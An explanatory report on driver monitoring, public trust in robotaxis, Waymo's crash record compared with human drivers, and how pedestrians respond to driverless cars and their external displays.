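Detecting impairment is harder than detecting gaze, since a drunk driver may look straight ahead. A US law requires impairment detection in new cars by 2027, but NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that it knew of no in-vehicle technology that could passively measure alcohol in a driver's blood or breath. It also said other sensor-based systems were not ready for cars sold to the public.

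### False alarms, annoyance and privacy

The reminders in the Tesla study came about once every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 mph. The driver already had a hand on the wheel for about half of them. Some of these drivers may have been looking at a phone, but others were probably watching the road.

A more accurate sensor would help, but false alerts can be common even when a monitor is usually right. Suppose a camera judges 1,000 ten-second stretches of driving, and the driver is inattentive in 20 of them. If it detects 95% of the inattentive stretches and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it gives 19 correct alerts and about 20 false ones in less than three hours. Drivers who get this many false alerts may start to dismiss the correct ones too. A less sensitive camera would give fewer false alerts but miss more real lapses.

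Drivers annoyed by monitoring may stop using the automation. IIHS says there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so for now these drivers may mainly lose convenience. The loss would be serious if the system clearly prevented crashes. Strict monitoring is harder to defend if it also leads people to switch off emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. Some drivers deliberately bypass the monitoring instead of giving up the automation.

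Privacy is a different kind of objection, because more accurate monitoring may make it stronger. A camera that can follow a driver's eyes can also record their face and perhaps their passengers, and an owner may reasonably worry about who will see the images. The car could reduce this risk by processing the images on board and deleting them at once, since an alert needs only an estimate of where the driver is looking and for how long. But crash investigators would then lose evidence such as the cabin photographs from the BlueCruise crashes. A compromise would be to save a few seconds of images only after a crash and clearly limit who may use them.

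## Do riders and the public trust robotaxis as much as they should?

Most Americans seem to trust robotaxis less than Waymo's crash record warrants. In May 2026, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, yet Waymo's cars have crashed about a third as often per mile as human drivers in the same cities. It is much harder to say whether people trust other companies' robotaxis too little or too much, because US companies don't have to publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

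### Half a million rides a week

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can ride without an adult in eight of its cities, so some parents trust the cars with their children.

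California accounts for much of this. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

Tesla, Motional and Amazon's Zoox are also expanding in US cities. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, operates mainly in China.

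### What people said in 2026

Two large national surveys took place in early 2026. Pew Research Center reported one in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, and Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* describes the other, the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) covers Los Angeles County. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov asked Americans to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

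Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers, released its survey in October. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* and Scripps News report the results, but neither gives the sample size. AAA surveys drivers about self-driving vehicles every year, and *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports the 2025 results.

| Survey | Sample and date | Have ridden | Comfort or trust |
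|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | 5%, in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable with riding, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Heartbeat | 8,567 US adults, February–March 2026 | 7%, in an autonomous vehicle | 25% comfortable riding alone, 16% with strangers |
| USC | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, 20 February–10 May 2026 | 5% in the past year, with a driverless ride-hailing service | 9% consider driverless vehicles safe from crashes |
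| YouGov | 1,112 US citizens, 1–5 May 2026 | 4%, in a driverless car | 7% think a driverless car is safer to ride in than one driven by an average person, 65% the reverse |
| Cox | Americans, reported in October 2026 | 18%, in a robotaxi | 55% open to using robotaxis |
| AAA | 888 US drivers, 9–13 January 2025 | Not reported | 13% would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, about 60% afraid |

The poll results vary less than they seem to. Including people who are "somewhat comfortable", Pew's comfortable total is 23%, close to Heartbeat's 25%. In a separate poll of 1,002 US adults, YouGov found that 22% would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount. Cox's 55% is much higher, probably because people can be "open to" a ride without being comfortable with one.

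People in Britain are even warier. In YouGov's British version of the taxi poll, 17% expressed a great deal or a fair amount of trust. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Doubts were common worldwide before most people could have seen a robotaxi. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that 65% of people polled in 2021 said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver.

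People can feel uncomfortable with robotaxis without believing they are dangerous, just as a person may know that flying is safe and still dislike it. YouGov's comparison with an average driver is therefore the best of these questions for studying calibration, because crash data can show whether the answer is right.

### Why do some surveys find so many more riders?

Cox found that 18% of respondents had used a robotaxi, more than twice the share in the Heartbeat survey and over three times the share in Pew's. The Cox results came out about seven months after the other two surveys, and Waymo grew quickly during that time, but not enough to explain the difference.

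The US has about 270 million adults. For the share who had ridden to rise from 7% to 18%, about 30 million people would have had to take their first ride in about 30 weeks, or a million a week. Waymo reported only about half that many paid rides a week, and many of its riders are regulars. Several people can share a ride, but nearly every ride would have had to carry two newcomers, which is unlikely.

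The Los Angeles survey also makes the 18% figure hard to believe. Only 5% of people there had used a driverless service in the past year, even though the county is one of Waymo's largest markets. Most Americans live in places with no robotaxis.

Even 7% may be a little high, since it amounts to about 19 million people. If Waymo's weekly rides rose steadily from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026, it gave about 25 million rides over that period, including repeat trips. Some respondents may have been thinking of a driverless shuttle, or of a friend's Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still needs a driver. Careless answers also distort the result more when the true share is small. Differences in how the companies recruited respondents may explain some of the rest.

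These errors affect both the count of riders and the findings about trust. If some of the "riders" in a survey have never been in a robotaxi, their opinions cannot show how riding in one affects trust.

### Does a first ride build trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with driverless cars than people who haven't. In the Heartbeat survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone. Pew found that 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. In Cox's survey, 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after riding in one.

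But people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to ride in one. Out of 1,000 people like those in the Heartbeat survey, 70 have ridden, and about 50 of those are comfortable. Of the 930 who have not ridden, about 195 are comfortable. If no ride had changed anyone's mind, then 20% of comfortable people and about 2.6% of uncomfortable people had taken a ride. That would make comfortable people about eight times as likely to ride, which is plausible because few people would pay for a ride that frightens them.

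If riders instead started out no more comfortable than everyone else, about 15 of the 70 would have been comfortable beforehand, and riding would have made another 35 comfortable. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Either way, so few people have ridden that riding can hardly have raised comfort across the population by more than 3.5 percentage points.

There is direct evidence that early riders were unusual. The data company YipitData identified 268 established Uber customers who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. In the first half of that year, they had averaged 18.6 Uber trips each, 72% more than customers who never used Waymo. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were also more likely to be men, aged 25 to 44, well paid and highly educated. Of people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree.

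The 83% in Cox's survey avoids one of these problems because it describes a change in the same riders. But riders had to remember what they used to think, and someone who enjoyed the trip may remember having been more nervous than they were. The figure also doesn't show how large the improvement was or whether it lasted.

Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in cities where Waymo operates are more accepting of autonomous vehicles than people elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day may well reassure people. But Waymo chooses its cities, and may have started where people already liked new technology.

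A randomised study would separate these explanations. When Waymo opens in a new city, it could invite people from its waiting list in random order and ask everyone on the list how much they trust robotaxis, both before the first invitations and a month later. This would measure the effect of a ride on people who want one. To learn about reluctant people, researchers would have to pay a random half of them to ride, and some would still refuse.

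### What can a rider learn from one trip?

Even if riding builds trust, it may not calibrate it. Drivers learn little about rare crashes even from thousands of uneventful miles, and a rider learns far less from one trip. At the rates in the next part of this section, the chance of a police-reportable crash on a five-mile trip is about 6 in a million with Waymo and 20 in a million with a human driver. More than 99.99% of trips with either would end without such a crash.

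A rider who concludes from one pleasant trip that Waymo is safer than a human driver may be right, but has very little evidence.

Even riders do not trust robotaxis completely. Three in four people in the Heartbeat survey wanted to be able to take control manually if something went wrong, and riders were just as likely to want this as non-riders.

### How safe have Waymo's cars been?

The best independent comparison comes from IIHS. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The robotaxis had covered about 50 million miles without a driver. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), they had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

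The Waymo figure rests on only 64 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between about 60% and 76%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but IIHS warned that it had too little data there to draw conclusions.

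The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies must report even very minor robotaxi crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Hughes (2026) is sceptical of the result in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, partly because data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through.

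This concern is reasonable because the descriptions leave things out. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to crashes from all US operators. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model labelled 20 as not reportable, each time because the company's description did not mention the airbag.

The table shows how much the result would change under some invented assumptions.

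| Assumption | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS's figures are right | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Human drivers failed to report half of their comparable crashes | 1.28 | 8.12 | 84% lower |
| IIHS missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes | 2.56 | 4.06 | 37% lower |
| The human driver is sober and careful, and crashes half as often as average | 1.28 | 2.03 | 37% lower |
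| IIHS missed half, and the human driver is careful | 2.56 | 2.03 | 26% higher |

Even if IIHS had missed half of Waymo's crashes, Waymo would still be safer than the average driver. It is less certain that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. In YouGov's survey, 72% of people said a car they drove themselves was safer to ride in than a driverless one. Some of them may be right, but probably not all, since the average driver's crash rate includes their own crashes.

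IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but this overstates the benefit to a rider because robotaxis often drive empty between trips, when there is no passenger to injure. Jang found injuries in 28% of 167 robotaxi crashes, but in 44% of the 80 crashes where the robotaxi had a passenger. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's injury crashes, the reduction would shrink from 81% to about 70%. This is a rough estimate because it combines two studies and relies on a small number of crashes with passengers.

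Deaths are still too rare to compare robotaxis with human drivers. US crashes killed 39,254 people in 2024, or about 1.2 for every 100 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the national rate, that distance would result in two or three deaths, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the comparison.

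### Waymo's own studies and a change of tone at IIHS

Most of the earlier evidence came from Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and compared eleven types of crash with human benchmarks. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Trent Victor, who co-wrote the comparison, earlier led the Volvo test-track experiments on drivers who failed to react.

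An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles similarly found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The YouGov survey took place two months before the IIHS study came out. A company's research on its own product can be sound, but the public had some reason to discount it. The 15% of respondents who answered "not sure" may have been better calibrated to the evidence they had than someone who believed every company announcement.

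IIHS was cautious until shortly before it published its results. On 10 July 2026, WTOP quoted its president, David Harkey, as saying that researchers needed "a lot more data" to judge how these systems compared with human drivers, and that this could take several more years. About two weeks later, he said the institute's results showed Waymo's cars to be safer "on a limited scale". The two statements are compatible if the first is about robotaxis in general and the second is about one company in four cities.

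### One company's record does not cover the others

Waymo's good record is not a reason to trust a Zoox or Tesla robotaxi. In the IIHS data, 50 of the police-reportable crashes involved Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involved Zoox. These counts mean little without mileage. Ten crashes would be a worse rate than the average human driver's over 2 million miles, but a better rate than Waymo's over 10 million.

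Tesla's robotaxi service started in 2025, after the study period, and Apollo Go's Chinese cars don't appear in the US reports. Jang's approach does cover several companies, because it compares types of crash instead of crash rates. Jang found that robotaxis were rarely the vehicle that ran into another from behind, and this still seemed true after excluding the operator with the most crashes. But a company's cars could have few crashes of that type and still crash often.

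Even Waymo's record from 2021–2024 may not apply to its future rides. The company has since added many cities, and in May 2026 it introduced a new vehicle, the Ojai, designed to cope better with extreme weather. A rider in a snowy city would be relying on the car to drive in conditions that the earlier data hardly covered.

The survey questions are about "driverless cars" or "robotaxis" as a group, so they cannot show whether people trust one company but not another, such as Waymo but not Tesla. The surveys do show that some people distinguish between conditions. In the YouGov taxi poll, 29% of Americans said they would feel comfortable only in good weather.

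### How does trust change after a failure?

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. In AAA's 2024 survey, 9% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and a year later 13% did. This suggests that trust did not keep falling after the crash. However, sampling error alone could produce an increase of about that size, and neither survey measured trust just before the crash.

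More recently, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and a power cut in San Francisco left many of them stuck in the street. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026, while their willingness to consider using it rose. The failures may have damaged Waymo's image and its expansion to new cities may have attracted customers, but neither explanation can be confirmed from the tracking data. Vanessa Ton of Cox Automotive also thinks that high-profile incidents have made people slower to accept autonomous vehicles.

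Ordinary polls often miss such effects. If trust really fell from 13% to 10% after a crash, polls of 900 people before and after it would miss the change about half the time.

A fall in trust can be justified. After the power cut, a rider had good reason to doubt that a Waymo would get them home during another one, but little new reason to expect a crash. The school-bus violations gave parents more reason to worry about children getting off a bus than about robotaxi passengers. A well-calibrated person would trust the car less in the situation where it failed, then regain that trust once there was evidence of a fix.

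News coverage makes it harder for people to calibrate their trust, because it tends to report numbers of crashes rather than rates. According to the Los Angeles Times, crashes involving Waymos tripled in Los Angeles County last year, while the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. For example, if the cars drove five times as far and had three times as many crashes, their crash rate would have fallen by 40%. About 80% of this year's crashes involving Waymos in the county caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

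### Objections that are not mistakes about safety

A taxi driver might believe that Waymo's cars crash a third as often as human drivers do and still oppose them because they threaten the driver's job. This driver's trust in the cars is well calibrated. Their objection is about who gains and who loses, so better crash data would not resolve it.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied public concerns about driverless cars using answers from 4,631 US adults to a 2021 Pew survey. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports that about 85% expected the cars to cause job losses. About 46% thought they would widen the gap between rich and poor, while 6% thought they would narrow it. More than 62% said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one.

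People with more education, higher incomes or more awareness of automated vehicles were more willing to ride, but they were also more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality. This suggests that these worries don't come mainly from ignorance of the technology. The answers are five years old, but the worry about jobs persists. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions.

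People can also want regulation without misjudging how safe robotaxis are. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such rules, so the poll's wording may have favoured them. Similarly, 64% of the non-riders in Cox's survey wanted an autonomous vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. They were saying how safe the cars should be, not how safe they think the cars are now, and Waymo may already meet that standard.

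Informing people about the technology may therefore increase acceptance less than companies hope. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in J.D. Power's 2026 survey, up from 43% two years earlier, while confidence in the technology did not change. But people can learn the definition without learning anything about crash rates, so this does not show that they would ignore good evidence on safety.

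People can also choose a robotaxi for reasons unrelated to crashes. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with drivers, such as Uber. A woman going home late at night might reasonably choose a Waymo even if she thought it slightly more likely to crash. The low crash-safety rating in Los Angeles is hard to interpret because the survey could not distinguish distrust of Waymo's technology from distrust of how other drivers would react to it.

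To separate these attitudes, researchers could ask people which car they think is safer, tell a random half of them about the IIHS result, and then ask everyone whether they would ride in a Waymo and whether their city should allow the service. If the informed half were more willing to ride but no more willing to allow the service, doubts about safety would explain only part of the opposition.

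## Do pedestrians and other road users trust driverless vehicles appropriately?

People who distrust robotaxis can refuse to ride in them but may still have to cross the street in front of them. In field studies, most pedestrians crossed in front of apparently driverless cars without trouble. In a simulator, though, a light on a car wrongly signalled that it would stop, and about a third of participants were in the road as the car drove past. It is less clear whether people on real streets trust robotaxis too much, because that depends on how often the cars would fail to stop for them.

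### What a pedestrian has to judge

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge whether an approaching car has detected them, will give way and can still stop in time. Some cues come from a human driver and others from how the car moves. Designers have also proposed external displays, which use lights, text or symbols to show people outside what the car is doing or will do.

| Question | Cue from a human driver | Cue from the car's motion | Possible cue from a display |
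|---|---|---|---|
| Has it detected me? | Driver turns to look | Car slows as the pedestrian reaches the kerb | Eyes that turn towards the pedestrian |
| Will it give way? | Nod or hand gesture | Early, steady braking | Symbol, text or light band |
| Can it stop in time? | None | Speed and distance | None |

From 30 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop, so it can't stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, however good its software is. If it takes half a second to detect a pedestrian and start braking, it needs about 18 metres, or 25 on a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s².

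Researchers disagree about how much pedestrians rely on drivers' faces. *On face value* (Large, Harvey et al., 2025) reports that some studies of ordinary traffic stress the importance of eye contact, while others find little of it. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee et al., 2024) cites research suggesting that pedestrians depend on a car's speed, time to arrival and stopping distance. If so, they may lose less information than expected when the driver's seat is empty.

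Motion can mislead too, since a car may slow down for a turn or for somebody else.

### Crossing in front of a hidden driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how people would react to a car without a human driver, which California did not yet allow on public streets. They hid the driver inside a costume that looked like the car's seat. He could see out through thin black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The team also added fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" to the car.

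Cameras recorded 67 encounters on Stanford's campus, 49 at the exit of a car park and 18 at a roundabout busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people the researchers interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car had no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself.

Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both met it on the second day, when the driver approached faster, braked later and briefly set off again just as people were about to cross. One pedestrian described waiting, starting to cross and then stopping because the car had moved. Just one person seemed upset, and said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver.

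This is fairly good evidence that people can cross without eye contact or a display, but weaker evidence that they trusted the car the right amount. At the car park, pedestrians had right of way and cars had to stop, so it was reasonable to cross in front of any car. People on a Silicon Valley campus may also be unusually interested in technology. Rothenbücher and colleagues say that people seemed to accept that the car was still learning, but that is a reason to be more cautious around it.

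The Stanford study did not include an ordinary car for comparison, but a Dutch study did. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues observed 130 pedestrians and found that they behaved differently when the driver was hidden. Compared with people on their own, groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer and at a normal car for less time. Longer looks could mean caution or curiosity.

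Pedestrians may also trust a vehicle more in some places than in others. *eHMI* (2021), a review of external displays, describes research on WEpods, automated shuttle buses on a Dutch campus. People said they felt safe near the shuttles but distrusted them when walking across the road away from a marked crossing. This seems sensible, because it is clearer who should yield at a marked crossing.

### How driving style affects trust

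Jayaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, had 30 people cross in front of automated cars in virtual reality. The cars drove defensively, normally or aggressively, and some of the crossings had traffic signals. Both driving style and signals affected trust, and the effect of driving style depended on whether there was a signal, possibly because pedestrians rely partly on a signal when there is one, and without one they can judge only by the car's behaviour.

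According to the University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*, people who trusted the cars more passed closer to them and looked at them less. Jayaraman calls this over-trust, but it is over-trust only if the cars were less likely to yield than people assumed.

Jayaraman's team suggests that cars could adjust their driving to produce the right amount of trust. This would be difficult on a busy street, where a car may encounter pedestrians who trust it too much and too little at the same time.

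### The case for external displays

Before a car's braking becomes obvious, a display could show pedestrians that the car is preparing to yield. It could also reassure people who want a sign that the car has detected them. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (2023) reports that displays increased participants' trust and sense of security. A human-like display increased trust more than one based on conventional road signals.

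Large's team tested three displays on a vehicle with a hidden driver on real roads: a human face, a car motif and an abstract design. They recorded 520 pedestrians on video and collected 64 survey responses. The face attracted more and longer glances than the other displays and was the most popular. The abstract design was the least clear and least trusted.

But many of the pedestrians said they still relied on the vehicle's movement when deciding whether to cross. Someone who wants a display won't necessarily cross more safely with one, and a face that attracts longer glances could distract a pedestrian from a car in the next lane.

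A robotaxi's display also shouldn't say "WALK", because a driver in the next lane may not stop. Large and colleagues describe a general consensus that displays should show what the car is doing and not tell people to cross. Under the UK's Highway Code, drivers likewise should not wave or flash their lights to invite pedestrians across.

### What people did when the display was wrong

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) tested a car's external display on 18 people in virtual reality. A green figure on the front of the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. Each person faced the car 12 times. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth encounter.

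All nine waited. Their trust in the display, confidence in the car and feeling of safety dropped sharply, then recovered by the next trial. Afterwards, only two said the car had not behaved as they expected.

The paper presents the quick recovery as a possible basis for over-trust, but nobody in the experiment stepped in front of a moving car. The group statistics also provide little evidence. They cover all 12 trials, and participants who saw the error felt safer on average (4.31 out of 5) than those who did not (3.88).

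The experiment was also too small to be reassuring. The researchers alternated between two errors, so only four or five people saw the dangerous one, in which the car showed the green figure and drove on. The others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped, and waited when they could have crossed. Even if 35% of people would step out after the dangerous error, there is a 12% to 18% chance that nobody in a group of four or five would.

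In the larger experiment, people did step into the road. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people walk across a single-lane virtual street. A pulsing white light band on the car signalled that it was yielding. The light came on a second before the car began to brake for one group and a second after for the other.

Before the 37th trial, participants had seen the light 18 times, and the car had yielded each time. On the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 mph. It reached the participant 2.8 seconds later, and 35% of the participants were on the road as it passed. Some had started walking as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car was not slowing down.

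The participants over-relied on the light, since they could have checked whether the car was braking. Eighteen correct signals rule out only failure rates above about 15%, with 95% confidence. However, the researchers had told participants what the light meant, and it was not unreasonable to believe the researchers.

Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 and recovered on the next trial. Such a quick recovery is hard to justify, because a pedestrian who relied twice a day on a display that was wrong once in 19 times would see a false signal about every ten days.

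The light failed again on the last trial. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road as the car passed, but some people in the late-light group were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more mistakes. They suggest that people in the early-light group had learned from the first failure to wait and check that the car was slowing.

A display can cause this error even when it works correctly. A robotaxi might signal that it is yielding to someone farther down the road, and a nearer pedestrian might think the signal is for them. The researchers recommend teaching people about this. That would be harder than instructing drivers, because a pedestrian may be a child or a tourist who has never seen a robotaxi.

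### Do cars need displays at all?

*External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) reviews arguments for and against external displays on driverless vehicles. Supporters say the displays are vital because they fill the gap in social interaction left by the absent driver. The strength of this argument depends on how good the evidence is that pedestrians and drivers communicate much in the first place.

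The Stanford study suggests that most people can manage without displays. Rothenbücher's team points out that pedestrians already cross when they can't see the driver, such as at night. Adding signals can also be unhelpful. In the *Virtual Reality Study on Pedestrians' Perceived Trust*, average trust in cars or roads with displays was 5.1 without traffic lights and 4.6 to 4.7 with them. The researchers suggest that people may have had too many things to look at.

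Displays seem most useful once a car has stopped. Pedestrians can tell from a moving car's braking that it is giving way, but they can't tell when a stationary car will set off again. The hesitation at Stanford came mostly from a car that stopped and then restarted. A light that meant "this car will stay still until you have crossed" could help. If the light were wrong, the danger would usually be lower than with a car travelling at 30 mph, because the car would be starting from rest. None of the experiments above tested such a light on its own.

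### Do virtual crossings match real ones?

It would be unethical to show pedestrians a false signal in front of a car that won't stop, so the evidence on display failures comes from virtual reality. As in driving simulators, the lack of danger may affect how people behave. Kaleefathullah's team excluded seven of the 60 participants from its main analysis because they had walked in front of non-yielding cars in more than six of 18 trials, including one who had done so 17 times.

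The remaining participants seem to have taken the danger more seriously, rating the risk during the failures at about 8 or 9 out of 10. Even so, the 35% figure is a poor estimate of how many people would step out on a real street.

Virtual reality may also make people pay too much attention to a car's display. A participant usually faces a single car, knows what its signals mean and has nothing else to do. A real pedestrian might be late for work, talking to a friend or watching several cars, and might never notice the display. In Holländer's experiment, people could walk only a few steps and some were afraid of hitting the wall, which could have made them more hesitant.

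Hidden-driver studies avoid most of these problems. They are better for learning what pedestrians notice, while virtual reality is better for studying how pedestrians respond to dangerous failures. If pedestrians on a real street seldom look at a light band, a virtual study will exaggerate both the band's benefits and the harm it does when it fails.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

Pedestrians may take advantage of cautious robotaxis because they correctly trust the cars to give way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but a collision is the worst result for both.

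In this invented version, getting through without waiting is worth 1 point and waiting is worth 0. In a collision, the pedestrian loses far more points than the car's owner.

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Pedestrian 1, car 0 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 0, car 0 | Pedestrian 0, car 1 |

The two stable outcomes are that the pedestrian goes and the car yields, or that the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. In each, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

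Let *f* be the chance that the car drives on when the pedestrian steps out. The average value of stepping out is then:

(1 − *f*) × 1 − *f* × 1,000

This is above zero only if *f* is less than 1 in 1,001.

| Chance that the car drives on | Average value of stepping out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (a human driver who may be distracted) | −9.0 | Wait |
| 1 in 10,000 (a cautious robotaxi) | 0.9 | Go |
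| None | 1 | Go |

A pedestrian who is certain that a car will yield has no reason to wait, so the car has to give way every time. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball's (2016) summary of his article, describes a possible future in which pedestrians cross at will and city traffic slows to a crawl. Cyclists with the same certainty could ride in the middle of the lane.

This behaviour may be inconsiderate or illegal, but the pedestrian's trust is well founded. That trust becomes over-trust if they step out too close for the car to stop, or if they think the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, perhaps because it is dark.

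The result also depends on the invented numbers. If the penalty for a collision were 100,000 points instead of 1,000, the pedestrian would wait even for the robotaxi in the table.

Pedestrians also need to know which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. With the numbers in the table, a pedestrian who could not tell robotaxis from other cars should step out only if at least 91% of the cars were robotaxis. Roof sensors make many robotaxis easy to recognise in daylight. A display that identified a car as automated would make it easier still, helping both nervous pedestrians and those who want to exploit its cautious driving.

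A company could respond by making its cars drive more assertively, for example by creeping forward while a pedestrian hesitates. If the cars still always braked for anyone who stepped out, this would work only by making pedestrians trust them too little. If the cars yielded less often, pedestrians used to the more cautious behaviour might step out when it was no longer safe.

On the second day of the Stanford study, some people slowed down or stopped when the car behaved more aggressively, which hints at how people might respond. But the study compared different people over a few hours, not the same neighbourhood before and after a change. A robotaxi company could learn more by recording how often pedestrians step out at the same crossings, and how often its cars have to brake hard, in the weeks before and after an update.

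### Testing, blocking and burning robotaxis

Some people test cars that seem to have no driver. Large's team cites a hidden-driver study by Currano and colleagues in which pedestrians played with the car to see what its sensors could do. In another, Moore and colleagues recorded aggression and "griefing", or deliberately annoying behaviour.

Testing a driverless car once provides very little information about how much to trust it. If the car stops, that rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Someone who jumps in front of a robotaxi for fun is therefore relying mostly on what they already believed about it.

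Someone who blocks a robotaxi by standing in front of it may trust its brakes completely but oppose the company that runs it. On video, they would look the same as someone who wrongly believes the car can stop in time however close it is.

Attacks on robotaxis are even weaker evidence of whether people trust the driving. In *Self-Driving Taxis Poised for Vicious Backlash*, Wilkins reports that crowds have repeatedly set Waymo cars on fire, which he attributes to anger. He also describes protests by ride-hailing drivers and unions in several cities. Wilkins doesn't count the fires or establish the attackers' motives, so researchers can't use the attacks to estimate how many people think robotaxis are dangerous.

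### Cyclists, other drivers and emergency crews

These experiments have focused more on pedestrians than on cyclists and drivers. Rothenbücher's team filmed cyclists at the roundabout but could not interview them because they were moving too fast. A cyclist has to predict a robotaxi's path as well as whether it will yield, so results from people standing at a kerb may not apply to cyclists.

Drivers can misjudge a robotaxi if they expect it to drive like a person. If it stops for a pedestrian who is only standing near the kerb, the driver behind may not be ready to brake. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite 2015 figures of five minor crashes in about 200,000 miles for Google's test cars, nearly ten times the officially reported national rate. They suggest that unusual driving may contribute to such crashes even when the automated car is not at fault.

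We can also learn little from the display experiments about people with impaired sight or hearing. All of Holländer's participants had normal or corrected vision. Kaleefathullah's simulator had no sound, and its participants were all aged 18 to 35. A light band is useless to a blind pedestrian, who may also find a quiet electric car hard to hear. A spoken message could help, but on a busy street they would have to work out which car it came from and whom it was meant for. A deaf pedestrian could see the light band but would miss a spoken message.

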